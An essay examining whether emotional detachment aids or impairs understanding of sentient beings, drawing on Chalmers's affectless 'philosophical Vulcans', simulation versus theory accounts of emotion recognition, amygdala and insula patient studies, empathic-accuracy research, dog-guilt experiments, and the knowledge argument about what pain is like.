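# Whether emotional detachment helps or hinders the understanding of sentient beings

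## What detachment, emotion and understanding mean

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether emotion helps or hinders people in understanding other beings. The debate is mainly about humans, who differ in how much they feel and how far they let their feelings guide them, but it also covers imagined and artificial agents that may feel nothing. The disagreement arises partly because the key terms have several meanings. "Detachment" can mean having no feelings, controlling them, being fair, or not caring. "Understanding" another being can mean anything from predicting what it will do to seeing why its pain matters.

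Suppose a conscious being that has never felt anything good or bad finds an octopus with a torn arm in a rock pool. The being must choose whether to leave the animal alone, give it a painkiller or kill it quickly. It doesn't need feelings to observe much of the relevant evidence. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, review experiments in which octopuses groomed their injured arms and preferred a chamber that contained a painkiller. After researchers injected rainbow trout with acetic acid, the fish rubbed their lips on the walls and floor of the tank and ate less, and morphine greatly reduced such effects. Inferring felt pain from such signs is uncertain, because some affective reactions in humans never become conscious, but an ordinary human observer faces the same uncertainty.

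The unfeeling being has no pain of its own to compare with the octopus's. It may not see why the octopus's preference for relief is a reason to provide relief, and may treat that preference as just another fact about octopuses. It may also have no idea how much such a reason should count against the errand that brought it to the beach.

### Affect, emotion and sentience

Affect is any felt state with a positive or negative quality, such as pain, pleasure, fear or joy. Researchers call that quality valence. An emotion is an affective state directed at something, such as fear of a dog or grief over a death. A gloomy mood that isn't about anything in particular is affect but not an emotion in this sense.

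Emotions also have parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her face changes, she is inclined to flee, and her attention fixes on the animal. Theorists disagree about which of these parts is essential, and neither philosophers nor scientists have settled on a definition. The dispute matters for detachment because some parts might occur without the others. For example, a being could appraise the bear as dangerous and run from it while feeling nothing unpleasant.

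Affect is a broader notion than emotion, and often a more useful one for animals. People do not usually call pain an emotion, but it has an affective part, which makes it feel bad, as well as a sensory part, which locates an injury. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, points out that some patients with sepsis report a sense of impending doom that has no location in the body, and suggests that other animals might have states as bad as pain without the sensory part. So the treatment of the octopus can raise a question about feeling even if the animal is not afraid or sad in any human sense.

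Birch defines a sentient being as one with the capacity for valenced experiences, meaning experiences that feel good or bad to it. "Sentience" also often means consciousness in general, the capacity for any experience, and sometimes only responsiveness to stimuli. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers finds that Richard Ryder, the animal rights activist who introduced the term "sentientism", conflates the first two meanings. Chalmers calls them "affective sentience" and "consciousness sentience". The being at the rock pool has only consciousness sentience, while the octopus, if the experiments are a fair guide, has both.

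### Four kinds of detachment

Absence of affect means having no capacity for good or bad feelings, like the being at the rock pool. As far as Chalmers knows, no human being is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences. Anhedonia, a syndrome that often accompanies major depression, greatly reduces pleasure but does not remove suffering.

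Regulation means having emotions and controlling how strongly one feels them or acts on them. A vet who pities the dog on her table but keeps her hands steady is regulating. Impartiality means giving equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them, as when a shelter worker gives the last dose of painkiller to the dog in the most pain, even though she is fonder of another. Indifference means not caring how another being fares. A driver shows indifference if he hits a fox, sees that it is still alive, and drives on because he is late.

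The driver may be full of affect, anxious about his meeting and furious about the dent. A lack of affect doesn't obviously bring indifference, since Chalmers thinks that a being without any could still make it a goal to help those around it. Impartiality can involve feeling too. *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* (Kauppinen, 2022) describes Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined third party, disinterested and well informed, whose feelings about an action set the standard for it. Regulation does not guarantee impartiality, because the vet with the steady hands may still treat her friend's dog ahead of a stranger's. Impartiality and indifference can go together, at least in a degenerate case, because someone who gives no weight to anybody's interests treats similar interests alike.

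A being without feelings cannot regulate them, so a study of surgeons who stay calm provides rather little evidence about what such a being could understand. Writers on "detachment" can easily confuse regulating emotion with lacking it.

### Philosophical Vulcans

The clearest example of beings without emotion comes from a thought experiment. In his book *Reality+* (2022), and again in *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", beings that consciously perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They are named after the Vulcans of the television series *Star Trek*, who do not fit this description. The *Star Trek* Vulcans have ordinary emotions that they have learned to regulate, go through bouts of wild emotion every few years, and can presumably feel bodily pain and pleasure. Mr Spock, the most famous of them, is half human.

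A philosophical Vulcan would not eat good food for pleasure or show anger. Chalmers thinks it could still have projects, such as advancing science, because it could judge a project important and be moved to act by that judgement. He points out that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure, and that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking", attribute them to different systems, and argue that each can occur without the other. If motivation can occur without affect, he finds it hard to see why it could not occur in a Vulcan, which lacks even the capacity for affect.

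That last step is weaker than the rest. Someone who files a tax return without feeling anything about it has still had feelings throughout her life, and may have learned from them what is worth doing. Creatures capable of both wanting and liking sometimes want without liking, but that doesn't establish what would happen in a creature that had never liked anything. Kant seems to have doubted that such a creature would be motivated at all. In a passage from his lectures that Chalmers quotes, Kant supposes rational beings with no faculty of pleasure and displeasure and concludes that "everything would be the same to them".

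The philosopher Declan Smithies develops this worry into an argument in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. Radioman does not want music or news, and he takes no pleasure in a radio's being on. He has a motive, but the act looks pointless even from his own point of view. Smithies argues that this is because Radioman lacks any disposition to feel pleased at the thought of the result, and that a desire gives someone a reason to act only through such a disposition. Vulcans lack all such dispositions, so on this view nothing matters to them, even if they pursue science as doggedly as Radioman turns on radios.

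Chalmers answers that Vulcans, unlike Radioman, believe that their ends are important. Smithies does not think this belief helps. He argues that a belief can't justify anything unless it has good grounds, and that even then it only passes on the justification those grounds provide, so justification has to start somewhere other than in belief. Chalmers replies that the same regress arises for beliefs about mathematics, where philosophers have familiar ways of stopping it. Beliefs about value, like mathematical ones, could rest on intuitions or on their fit with other beliefs of the same kind.

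That reply seems fair, but it assumes that a Vulcan can have beliefs about value. The philosopher Richard Chappell doubts this. In *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), he is inclined to think that an affectless being could not have the concept of something being wonderful. If he is right, a Vulcan that calls science "important" might only partly understand the word.

All three writers are chiefly concerned with whether Vulcans have moral status, meaning whether they matter morally for their own sake, which is a separate question from what Vulcans can understand. Smithies's argument counts less against Vulcans' understanding than it might appear to, because it concerns the reasons that an agent's own desires supply. He notes that it is compatible with the view that morality supplies other reasons, which need not align with anything the agent desires. The octopus's pain could therefore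 be a reason for the Vulcan at the rock pool to help, even if nothing mattered to the Vulcan for its own sake, but this leaves open whether the Vulcan could recognise that reason.

### Empathy and compassion

People use "empathy" for both abilities that the Vulcan would have and abilities that it would lack. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of inferring that a woman is sad from her diagnosis of depression and knowledge of what depression is. Affective empathy is feeling something like what someone else feels because they feel it, while being aware that the feeling is a response to theirs. A person who catches panic from a crowd lacks this awareness and experiences the panic as simply her own.

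Compassion is concern for another's suffering with a wish to relieve it, whether or not one shares the suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word for serious misfortunes and uses "sympathy" for something like a paper cut, but the attitude is the same in kind. On its account, a detached recognition that someone is suffering may be enough to produce sympathy, without any shared feeling. Conversely, affective empathy can overwhelm a person until she is too absorbed in her own distress to feel concern for the sufferer. These reactions tend to occur together, which is one reason researchers find them hard to tell apart. For example, a mourner at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, feel compassion for them, and also worry about the work she is missing.

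The Vulcan could have cognitive empathy, as far as the evidence about octopuses allows, but by definition it could not have affective empathy. Compassion is harder to classify. If concern is an emotion, as the encyclopedia's account of sympathy says, the Vulcan has no concern. Chalmers concedes that caring could be defined as affective, but he thinks that a being that judges something important and lives accordingly values it in a sense. Whatever we call the Vulcan's motive, it would be odd to call it indifferent if it treated the octopus's arm because it judged the pain to be bad.

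### Five kinds of understanding

Someone who says that the Vulcan does or does not "understand" the octopus could have any of five things in mind.

- Reading feelings is telling from behaviour and circumstances what another being feels and what it is likely to do. Psychologists who study this in people measure empathic accuracy, which is how closely one person's judgement of another's feelings matches what the other reports. An octopus reports nothing, so observers have to make do with where it goes and what it grooms.
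- Knowing what a feeling is like for the one who has it is phenomenal knowledge, the kind at issue in the philosopher Frank Jackson's "knowledge argument" about a scientist who has never seen colour.
- Grasping that a feeling is bad goes beyond knowing that the animal avoids it. It means seeing the pain as something that counts in favour of relief.
- Using moral concepts such as "cruel" or "wrong" can be a matter of repeating verdicts. Moral understanding asks for more: a grasp of why something is wrong that is good enough to judge new cases. A Vulcan that had memorised a rule about octopuses might be lost when it met an injured crab.
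- Weighing interests is giving each being its due, for instance when the octopus is in plain view and twenty trout are dying in the next pool.

These may not be independent. Grasping that pain is bad may require knowing what pain is like, and using moral concepts properly may require grasping that some things are bad, though philosophers dispute both links. But success at the first does not guarantee success at the last, since a torturer may read his victim very well.

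### Whether emotion distorts or is required

One general claim is that emotion distorts moral understanding. Bagnoli's *Introduction* to a volume on morality and the emotions gives the usual grounds, which are that emotions interfere with reasoning and supply motives that compete with moral ones. It adds a more radical worry that people in the grip of emotion are not in control of themselves. The rival claim is that moral understanding requires emotion, because emotions such as love and compassion are ways of perceiving the value of other beings. Kauppinen associates the first claim with Kant, for whom emotions were at best a consequence of moral judgements reached without them, and the rival claim with David Hume.

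The claims need not contradict each other, because something can be both indispensable and unreliable, as eyewitnesses are in many trials. Bagnoli recommends starting from the diversity of emotions, and Kauppinen's distinction between incidental and integral affect shows why that helps. Incidental affect comes from something other than what is being judged, like the bad temper that a vet brings in from a traffic jam and takes out on a careless owner. Integral affect is about the thing being judged, like her pity at the state of the dog. Hardly anyone would argue that the vet needs the bad temper to understand the case, and defenders of emotion have feelings like the pity in mind.

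Integral emotions can also mislead. Pity for an octopus in plain view may keep a rescuer from looking into the next pool, where the trout are. She could need to have felt pain to have phenomenal knowledge of what the octopus is going through, and her pity could still distort how she weighs its interests against those of the trout. The kind of detachment matters here too. If she regulated her pity or made a habit of impartiality, she might correct the comparison and still know what pain is like. A philosophical Vulcan would feel no pity, but it might not know what pain is like because it would never have felt any.

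## Reading and predicting what others feel

The unfeeling being at the rock pool had to judge the octopus's feelings from where the octopus went and what it groomed. People reading each other can use familiar faces and voices, and they have usually felt the same emotions. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people draw on those emotions when they read someone else. If people have to draw on them, a being that lacks an emotion should be bad at recognising it, however good its eyesight and reasoning.

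### Simulation and theory

According to the "theory" account, people read minds by applying knowledge of how minds work, most of which they could not put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example that someone who wants a result and believes an action will produce it will usually decide to take that action. An observer who knows that Steve wants a banana and that he thinks the shop has some can infer that he will go there. Similar rules could cover emotions. A person who meets a snake is usually afraid, and a frightened person's eyes usually widen.

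According to the "simulation" account, people use their own minds as models of other people's. A chess player can predict her opponent's next move by imagining herself in the opponent's position, deciding what she would do, and attributing that decision to her opponent. The philosopher Alvin Goldman extends this account to emotions. For example, Lisa sees John's disgusted face and feels some disgust herself, recognises the feeling as disgust, and judges that John is disgusted. Supporters often cite a brain-scanning experiment in which the left anterior insula, a region folded inside the brain, was active both when people smelled foul odours and when they watched films of disgusted faces. But this overlap doesn't establish that the activity contributes to recognition, because Lisa might recognise John's disgust first and feel queasy as a result.

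The accounts make different predictions about someone who lacks an emotion. If people recognise disgust by simulating it, a woman who cannot feel disgust cannot simulate it, so she should be bad at recognising it but read anger and joy as well as anyone. If people recognise disgust by inference, she could do well if she had some way of acquiring the right knowledge.

Many theorists now combine simulation with theory. Jane Heal, one of the founders of the simulation account, thinks that people simulate each other's reasoning but need a theory for states that don't arise through reasoning, such as the effects of a drug. A philosophical Vulcan might extend that division to all affect. It could simulate how a frightened man reasons from his beliefs and goals, and use a theory to understand his fear, as people do with the effects of a drug they have never taken.

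Simulation also has a characteristic error, attributing to others what one would feel oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as evidence for the simulation account, since people often make such errors. A Vulcan that relied on simulation would presumably expect everyone to be as calm as it was. Simulation still requires knowledge of the other person. Petraschka and Werner's *Empathic Understanding* gives the example of someone about to sit an oral exam. An observer can imagine him nervous or confident, but she has to know something about him to tell which is correct.

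### Patients who lost an emotion

In 2005 Goldman and Chandra Sripada argued for simulation from cases in which people had lost an emotion and could no longer recognise it in faces. The best-known patient is SM, a woman who lost both amygdalae, a pair of structures deep in the brain, to disease. In a 1994 study, she rated how strongly pictured faces expressed various emotions. Her ratings of fearful faces agreed less with normal ratings than those of any other brain-damaged patient tested, and later work suggested that her own experience of fear was abnormal too. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could not draw a frightened face either, though she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones.

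NK is the corresponding case for disgust. Science News' *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss* describes him as a 25-year-old man of average intelligence whose stroke had damaged his insula and putamen. Andrew Calder's team in Cambridge compared him with 20 uninjured adults. He was worse than they were at recognising disgust in faces, and he reported less disgust on a questionnaire about disgusting situations. His scores on similar questionnaires about anger and fear were normal.

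Yousefi Heris, a critic of simulation theory, sets out the reasoning that Goldman and Sripada built on such cases. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Damage that reduces someone's experience of one emotion also impairs her recognition of that emotion in faces, but not her recognition of other emotions.
2. This is what we should expect if people recognise an emotion by producing it in themselves.
3. It is puzzling if they use stored knowledge. Either knowledge about fear happens to sit in the same place as fear itself, for no obvious reason, or one region handles knowledge about every emotion, in which case damage to it should impair recognition of them all.
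4. So simulation is the better explanation.

The third premise leaves out the possibility that someone has all the knowledge she needs but still goes wrong because she doesn't collect the evidence. This possibility turned out to matter a great deal.

### SM and the eyes

In 2005, more than a decade after their first report on SM, Ralph Adolphs and his colleagues found that she did not spontaneously look at people's eyes. She neglected the eyes in every expression, but this impaired her recognition of fear most because the eyes are the most important feature for identifying it. She could often identify other emotions from the rest of the face. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fearful faces normally. Kennedy and Adolphs found the same reduced gaze when they tested her again, as they reported in *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from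 abnormal bottom-up attention* (2010).

This removes most of the support that SM's case gave to the simulation account. The theory account can easily explain her deficit, because an inference fails if one of its premises is missing. Her recovery is harder to explain by simulation. If she had been unable to recognise fear because she could not reproduce it, a better view of the eyes should not have helped.

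Goldman could reply that SM can reproduce fear. Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers (2009), in *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, note that she shows a normal range of emotion in social interaction. In *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (2013), Feinstein and colleagues had SM and two other patients with similar damage inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. I think this reply saves simulation from refutation but requires giving up the original argument, since SM would no longer be an example of someone who lacks the emotion. Whether or not the reply succeeds, we can't learn much about the Vulcan from her case.

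SM's case does suggest one way emotion could help recognition. BioEd Online's *terror shows only eyes* reports that she stopped looking at the eyes unless the researchers kept reminding her, and that Adolphs concluded the amygdala helps select what is worth looking at. Most people look at a frightened person's eyes without deciding to. A Vulcan might have to learn that eyes are informative and look at them deliberately.

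Other patients with amygdala damage fit the original argument badly. EP and GP, who had lost both amygdalae, took the same test as SM and rated fearful faces normally. According to Bastiaansen and colleagues, half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. Age at the time of damage may explain some of the difference. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* notes that people who suffer the damage later in life recognise fearful faces, whereas SM's damage arose very early. It also mentions the suggestion that the amygdala is needed to acquire knowledge about negative emotions but not to retrieve it. *Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces* describes a younger patient who fits this suggestion. SF, a 14-year-old with amygdala damage from the same disease as SM, reported low sensitivity to fear and was selectively bad at classifying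 fearful faces.

If the suggestion is right, it matters for a being that has never felt anything. An adult who loses her fear keeps what she learned while she had it, so we can't infer from her success whether she could have learned it without fear. But SF's difficulty might also come from years of not looking in the right place, as SM's apparently did.

*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reports that people with psychopathy experience less fear and are also worse at recognising it in faces, bodies and voices. Where someone looks can't explain difficulty recognising fear in voices, so the link between feeling fear and recognising it is harder to dismiss here than in SM's case. It is still only a correlation, and people who care little about others' fear may pay less attention to it.

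### Disgust and the body

The evidence about disgust is less consistent. Yousefi Heris points out that NK also made mistakes in recognising other emotions, such as surprise in nonverbal sounds and contempt in faces, and that he had no difficulty recognising disgust from pictures of scenes. Straube, Weisbrod and colleagues (2010), in *No impairment of recognition and experience of disgust in a patient*, used similar tests on a man with comparable damage and found that he felt and recognised disgust normally.

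NK's damage was on the left side of the brain and this man's was on the right, which may be why they differed. *Lateralized Deficits of Disgust Processing After Insula-Basal Ganglia Damage* (Holtmann, Bruchmann and colleagues, 2020) compared four men with damage on the left, four with damage on the right and 19 healthy men. No single test clearly separated the groups. But when the researchers combined the tests into one score for each emotion, the men with left-sided damage scored lower than the healthy men on disgust, and the men with right-sided damage scored higher. This makes it less likely that NK's case was a fluke. However, the patient groups were very small, and the combined score mixes recognition of faces with the men's reports of their own disgust, so we can't tell from it whether the two decline together.

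Studies of Huntington's disease, which damages some of the same regions, have larger samples. The philosopher Luca Barlassina argues that these patients have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, even though their perception and their knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still recognise disgust from visual evidence other than faces, so he proposes that people use simulation for faces and theory for much of the rest. But the evidence that their knowledge is intact is mixed. *Disgust and Huntington's disease* compared 14 patients with 14 healthy people and found that the patients were worse at classifying disgusting pictures and knew less about what disgusts people, although they handled disgust-related words normally. If patients have lost this knowledge too, the theory account can explain their poor recognition. Yousefi Heris adds that several studies, one with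 475 patients, found a decline in the recognition of all negative emotions.

None of this rules out a looser form of simulation. Bastiaansen and colleagues reject the idea that each emotion has its own brain region, and think that observers simulate several components of an emotion at once, including its facial movements and bodily sensations. Their best evidence is that damage to the right somatosensory cortex, which represents sensations from the body, makes people worse at recognising emotions in faces. People with facial paralysis show no striking impairment, so if observers do copy expressions, they can probably do it without moving their faces. A Vulcan with a body like ours might be able to simulate emotions this way, representing how a grimace feels in the cheeks and jaw without feeling anything unpleasant.

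### How psychologists measure accuracy

Most of these patients took tests with posed photographs, where an answer counts as right if it matches the picture's label or the usual response. Empathic accuracy is a stricter standard, because it compares a perceiver's judgement with what the target reports having felt. In psychologist William Ickes's method, researchers film a conversation. Each speaker then watches the recording, stops it wherever he remembers having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Perceivers see the recording stop at the same points and write down what they think he was thinking or feeling. Independent judges score how closely the two descriptions match.

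Other researchers use numerical ratings. The target watches the recording and rates how good or bad he felt from moment to moment, and perceivers rate his feelings on the same scale. Researchers can then separate tracking (whether the guesses rise and fall with the target's reports) from bias (whether the guesses are too high or too low on average). Suppose a target reports distress of 2, 5 and 8 at three moments.

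| Perceiver's guesses | Average error | Correlation with the reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4, 7, 10 | +2 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 5, 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first perceiver tracks the target's distress perfectly, but her guesses are always 2 points too high. The second also tracks it perfectly and has no average bias, but her guesses span only 2 points while his reports span 6, so she understates how much his distress changes. The third has no average bias either, but her guesses always move in the opposite direction from his distress.

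Detachment could affect these measures differently. A nurse who has learned to stay calm might notice every change in a patient's pain but still underestimate how bad it gets. A frantic parent might overestimate a child's distress all evening but track its changes very well. A correlation alone would not reveal either error. All these methods also measure accuracy against the target's own report, although people sometimes misdescribe their feelings.

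People who are more easily moved by others are not reliably better at judging what others feel. *It Takes Two* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2008) found that people who rated themselves higher in affective empathy were more accurate only when the person they were judging was expressive. In *Two Facets of Affective Empathy* (2020), Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer gave emotion-recognition tests to 431 people across two studies. Those who tended to feel concern for others in trouble did better, and those who tended to become distressed themselves did worse. These are correlations, but they suggest that a person who wants to read others well has more reason to regulate her distress than to get rid of her concern.

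### Thinking, imagining and asking

*Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?* (Ma-Kellams and Lerner, 2016) reports four studies with more than 900 participants in total. The first found that people commonly believe reading others is a matter of intuition. In the second and third, professionals who relied more on intuition were less accurate, both at inferring the feelings of a partner they had dealt with face to face and at judging emotions from pictures that showed only part of a face. In the fourth, participants prompted to think systematically were more accurate than those prompted to think intuitively.

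The fourth study matters most because it randomly assigned participants to different ways of thinking. It supports slowing down and reasoning about the evidence, but it doesn't show that having no emotions helps, since the careful thinkers presumably had as many emotions as anyone else and could use them as evidence.

Imagining another person's point of view seems to help less than people expect. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) report 25 experiments in which they told some participants to take another person's perspective. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling fake smiles from real ones, detecting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people in a preliminary survey expected the instruction to improve accuracy, but the experiments found no consistent benefit and, if anything, a slight loss. Participants who took the other's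 perspective relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the last experiment, talking to their partners first improved people's predictions, but only imagining their partners' perspectives did not.

Unsurprisingly, asking someone what she thinks helps predict what she will say. The null result for imagining is more interesting, but the experiments could only test whether telling participants to simulate helps. Participants who received no instruction may have been simulating anyway, so the result is not quite evidence against simulation.

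Related experiments suggest that using one's own feelings helps in predicting someone else's. Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, asked people to predict how a stranger had felt about each of 50 emotionally evocative pictures. Some predictors watched the stranger's face as he looked at the pictures, while others saw the pictures for themselves. Those who saw the pictures were substantially more accurate, largely because people react to such pictures in similar ways and their faces reveal less than observers think.

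A Vulcan could look at the pictures too, but it would have no reaction to consult. It would need to know how people usually respond to a snarling dog or a burned child, which it could learn from records of what people say, as a language model might. Saxe and Houlihan (2017), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, argue that ordinary observers do something similar. Facial expressions are ambiguous, so observers work out specific emotions from how they think a person interprets events in light of her goals, beliefs and values. Two runners may grimace alike at the finish, and an observer would need to know what each had hoped for to tell relief from disappointment. People can use their own emotions as an easy and fairly good way to fill gaps in such knowledge, at least when the other person is like them.

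### Misreading animals

Other animals are less like us, and people often read human emotions into them. Many dog owners believe that dogs show guilt after misbehaving by lowering their heads, avoiding their owner's gaze or slinking away. Alexandra Horowitz tested this with 14 dogs in *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"* (2009). Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. When the owner came back, they were told, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had eaten the treat. They scolded the dog if they were told it had.

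In Horowitz's experiment, dogs that had eaten a forbidden treat looked no guiltier than dogs that hadn't. Dogs showed more "guilty" behaviours when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a greater effect on the dogs that had obeyed. An owner who relied on the look would therefore often blame an innocent dog. Horowitz had handed some of the dogs the treat herself, so they may not have regarded eating it as disobedience. But *Behavioral Assessment and Owner Perceptions of Behaviors Associated with Guilt in Dogs* (Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi, 2012) reports an experiment in which dogs decided for themselves whether to take forbidden food. It again found no difference in guilty behaviour between obedient and disobedient dogs when their owners returned.

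These experiments do not show that dogs never feel guilt, or that a scolded dog feels nothing. The look may express fear of an angry owner, in which case the owner is right that the dog feels bad but wrong about why. It is also unclear whether the mistake comes from simulation. An owner may imagine how she would feel after stealing food, or she may apply a false rule about dogs picked up from other owners. A Vulcan could still make the second mistake, though not the first.

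People also judge a dog's feelings by what is happening around it. In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) edited videos so that a dog reacting to something pleasant appeared to be reacting to something unpleasant, and vice versa. Viewers judged the dog's mood more by the apparent situation than by its behaviour. Using the situation as evidence is reasonable among humans, who mostly agree about what is pleasant, but it is riskier with a species whose likes and dislikes the observer has not studied.

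The disadvantage of lacking emotions should therefore depend on whose feelings one is trying to read. To read a human, a Vulcan would have to gather a lot of information that most people get by consulting their own reactions. Those reactions are a poor guide to what an octopus feels, so both the Vulcan and the human would do better to test which chamber the animal prefers after an injury.

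## Knowing what a feeling is like

An observer can test which chamber an injured octopus prefers and learn that the animal is probably in pain and what relieves it. She can't learn from the test how the pain feels to the octopus. If she has ever burned her hand, she has at least some idea, but a philosophical Vulcan seems to have none, however many octopuses it has tested. Philosophers call what the Vulcan lacks "phenomenal knowledge", but they disagree about whether it is really knowledge, how much of it people can get second-hand, and what it adds to their understanding of someone else.

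### Mary and the burned hand

Frank Jackson published the standard thought experiment in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from lectures on a black-and-white screen. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* retells the story with pain. In one version, Mary was born with congenital insensitivity to pain, a condition that leaves people unable to feel any bodily pain. She knows all the physiology of pain, works out a cure for herself, and then burns her hand.

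1. Before the burn, Mary knew every physical fact about pain.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns what pain is like.
3. So there was something about pain that she did not know, even though she knew every physical fact about it.
4. So some facts about pain are not physical, and physicalism (the view that the world is entirely physical) is false.

Philosophers have argued mostly about the last step, but we need only the third to show that a Vulcan is missing something about the octopus. Many physicalists accept the third step, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists several ways they can do so. They can hold that Mary gains a new way of representing a physical fact she already knew, or that she becomes acquainted with pain much as a visitor becomes acquainted with a city. Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s and now defends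 physicalism.

Some physicalists, including Daniel Dennett, deny that Mary learns anything. They think we underestimate how much complete physical knowledge would tell her. If someone tried to fool her with a blue banana, she could scan her own brain, recognize the activity that occurs when people see blue, and realize the banana was the wrong color. She could presumably identify the pain of her burned hand in the same way. But this reply depends on her knowing every physical fact, and no one who studies octopuses knows nearly that much about them. So even if Dennett is right about Mary, an unfeeling zoologist could still fail to know what pain is like.

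David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow offered a different reply, the "ability hypothesis", which holds that Mary gains know-how but learns no new fact. After the burn she can remember pain, imagine it and recognise it when it comes back. Brian Loar raised what is now the usual objection, that people can reason with what Mary learns. A woman in early labour might think, "If it gets much worse than this, I'll want the epidural." Her thought about how the pain feels is part of an inference, and it is hard to see how an ability such as knowing how to swim could be.

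If Lewis is right, the Vulcan would lack an ability rather than knowledge of a fact, but it would not be much better off. It still could not imagine pain, and imagining pain is a large part of what people want when they ask someone to understand theirs.

### What the feeling explains

It is less obvious that knowing what a feeling is like helps anyone explain what others do. Petraschka and Werner point out that someone who has this knowledge may be no better at explaining why a person has the feeling, or why she acts as she does, than someone who only knows facts about her. For example, an observer who has never felt pain can still say that Mary pulled her hand away because the stove hurt her and people avoid what hurts.

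Mørch answers that this observer cannot explain why people avoid what hurts. Before the burn, Mary could explain this avoidance by physiology, physiology by chemistry, and chemistry by physics, but she would end at basic laws that could conceivably have been different. After the burn, she understands that people avoid pain because it feels like *this*, and she has no further question to ask. Before feeling pain or pleasure, she could have conceived of beings who sought intense pain for its own sake and fled from bliss, but someone who has felt both finds such beings very hard to imagine.

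Mørch adds the case of Maya, who has never felt pain or heard that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict from that single experience that she and anyone else who has this feeling will try to avoid it unless they have some other reason not to. Scientists can't predict regularities this way, because they have to observe many instances or rely on laws that someone else confirmed by observation.

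People put up with pain, for instance when cleaning a wound, but they have other motives for doing so. Patients with pain asymbolia are a harder case because they report pain that they have no inclination to avoid. One could reply that they still have the sensory part of pain but have lost the affective part, so they no longer feel what Mary felt. That would save Mørch's claim by narrowing it to pain that feels bad. A Vulcan that felt only the sensory part of pain would then be in much the same position as these patients, except that the patients may remember pain that felt bad.

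A Vulcan with good records could still predict that people will avoid pain, but would know this only as a regularity, like the fact that magnets attract iron. Mørch distinguishes her claim from the philosopher Guy Kahane's further claim that feeling pain also teaches people why it is bad.

### Bats and octopuses

Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) is about creatures whose senses differ from ours. Many bats find their way by listening for the echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but she learns only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. Nagel thought humans cannot imagine what it is like for the bat.

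The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the limits of human imagination a distraction from the argument about physicalism, because physicalists have no obvious commitments about them. Those limits matter a great deal to anyone who wants to understand a bat. But Nagel's example concerns perception, and a creature's affect may be less foreign to us than its senses. An octopus can taste with its suckers, so nobody fully knows what a torn arm feels like to it. If the injury feels bad to the octopus, though, a person who has been hurt may know something about that badness without knowing anything about the taste.

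This assumes that feeling bad is similar enough in octopuses and humans, which no one has shown. It is a weaker assumption than that of similar sensations, and anyone who worries about the octopus's suffering probably makes it already. By contrast, if the Vulcan had sonar, it might know what finding a moth by its echo is like but have no idea how bad it is for a bat to be caught in a net.

### Learning second-hand

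Lewis wrote that people can't know what a skunk smells like until they smell one. The philosopher L. A. Paul takes the same view of becoming a parent. Yet Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and politicians who might send them. Such readers probably learn something from it about what war is like.

In *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, Cath (2018) argues that both views contain some truth, because knowledge of an experience comes in grades. Marlantes has "gold-standard" knowledge of war, since his idea of how war feels comes from attending to his own experience. A scholar who has read everything about war but has experienced nothing like it has "bronze-standard" knowledge. She knows truths about how war feels but can't connect them with any feeling of her own.

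Between them is "silver-standard" knowledge, which draws on experiences that resemble the one in question. Cath's example is an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has dealt with badly injured, traumatised and sometimes violent people. From veterans or their books, she can learn which of her experiences were like theirs, and how. She can then think of war as feeling partly like *that*. Books can't give her gold-standard knowledge, but they can raise her from bronze to silver in this way.

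Knowledge of an experience can also vary in amount. Someone who has studied only soldiers' guilt and shame knows less about war than someone who has also studied their elation and comradeship. A Vulcan could know more truths about how war feels than any single veteran. It might have silver-standard knowledge of the noise and the cold, but its knowledge of the fear and the grief would stay at bronze because it has never felt anything relevantly similar.

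Paul concludes from her view that people who have never had a child cannot work out, even approximately, how good or bad having one would be for them. Cath replies that they may not need gold-standard knowledge for a rough estimate, since they may have babysat or looked after younger siblings. This reply does not help a Vulcan, which has no similar feelings to estimate from. A Vulcan could learn from patients' reports that kidney stones are usually worse than a broken arm and still not know how bad either is.

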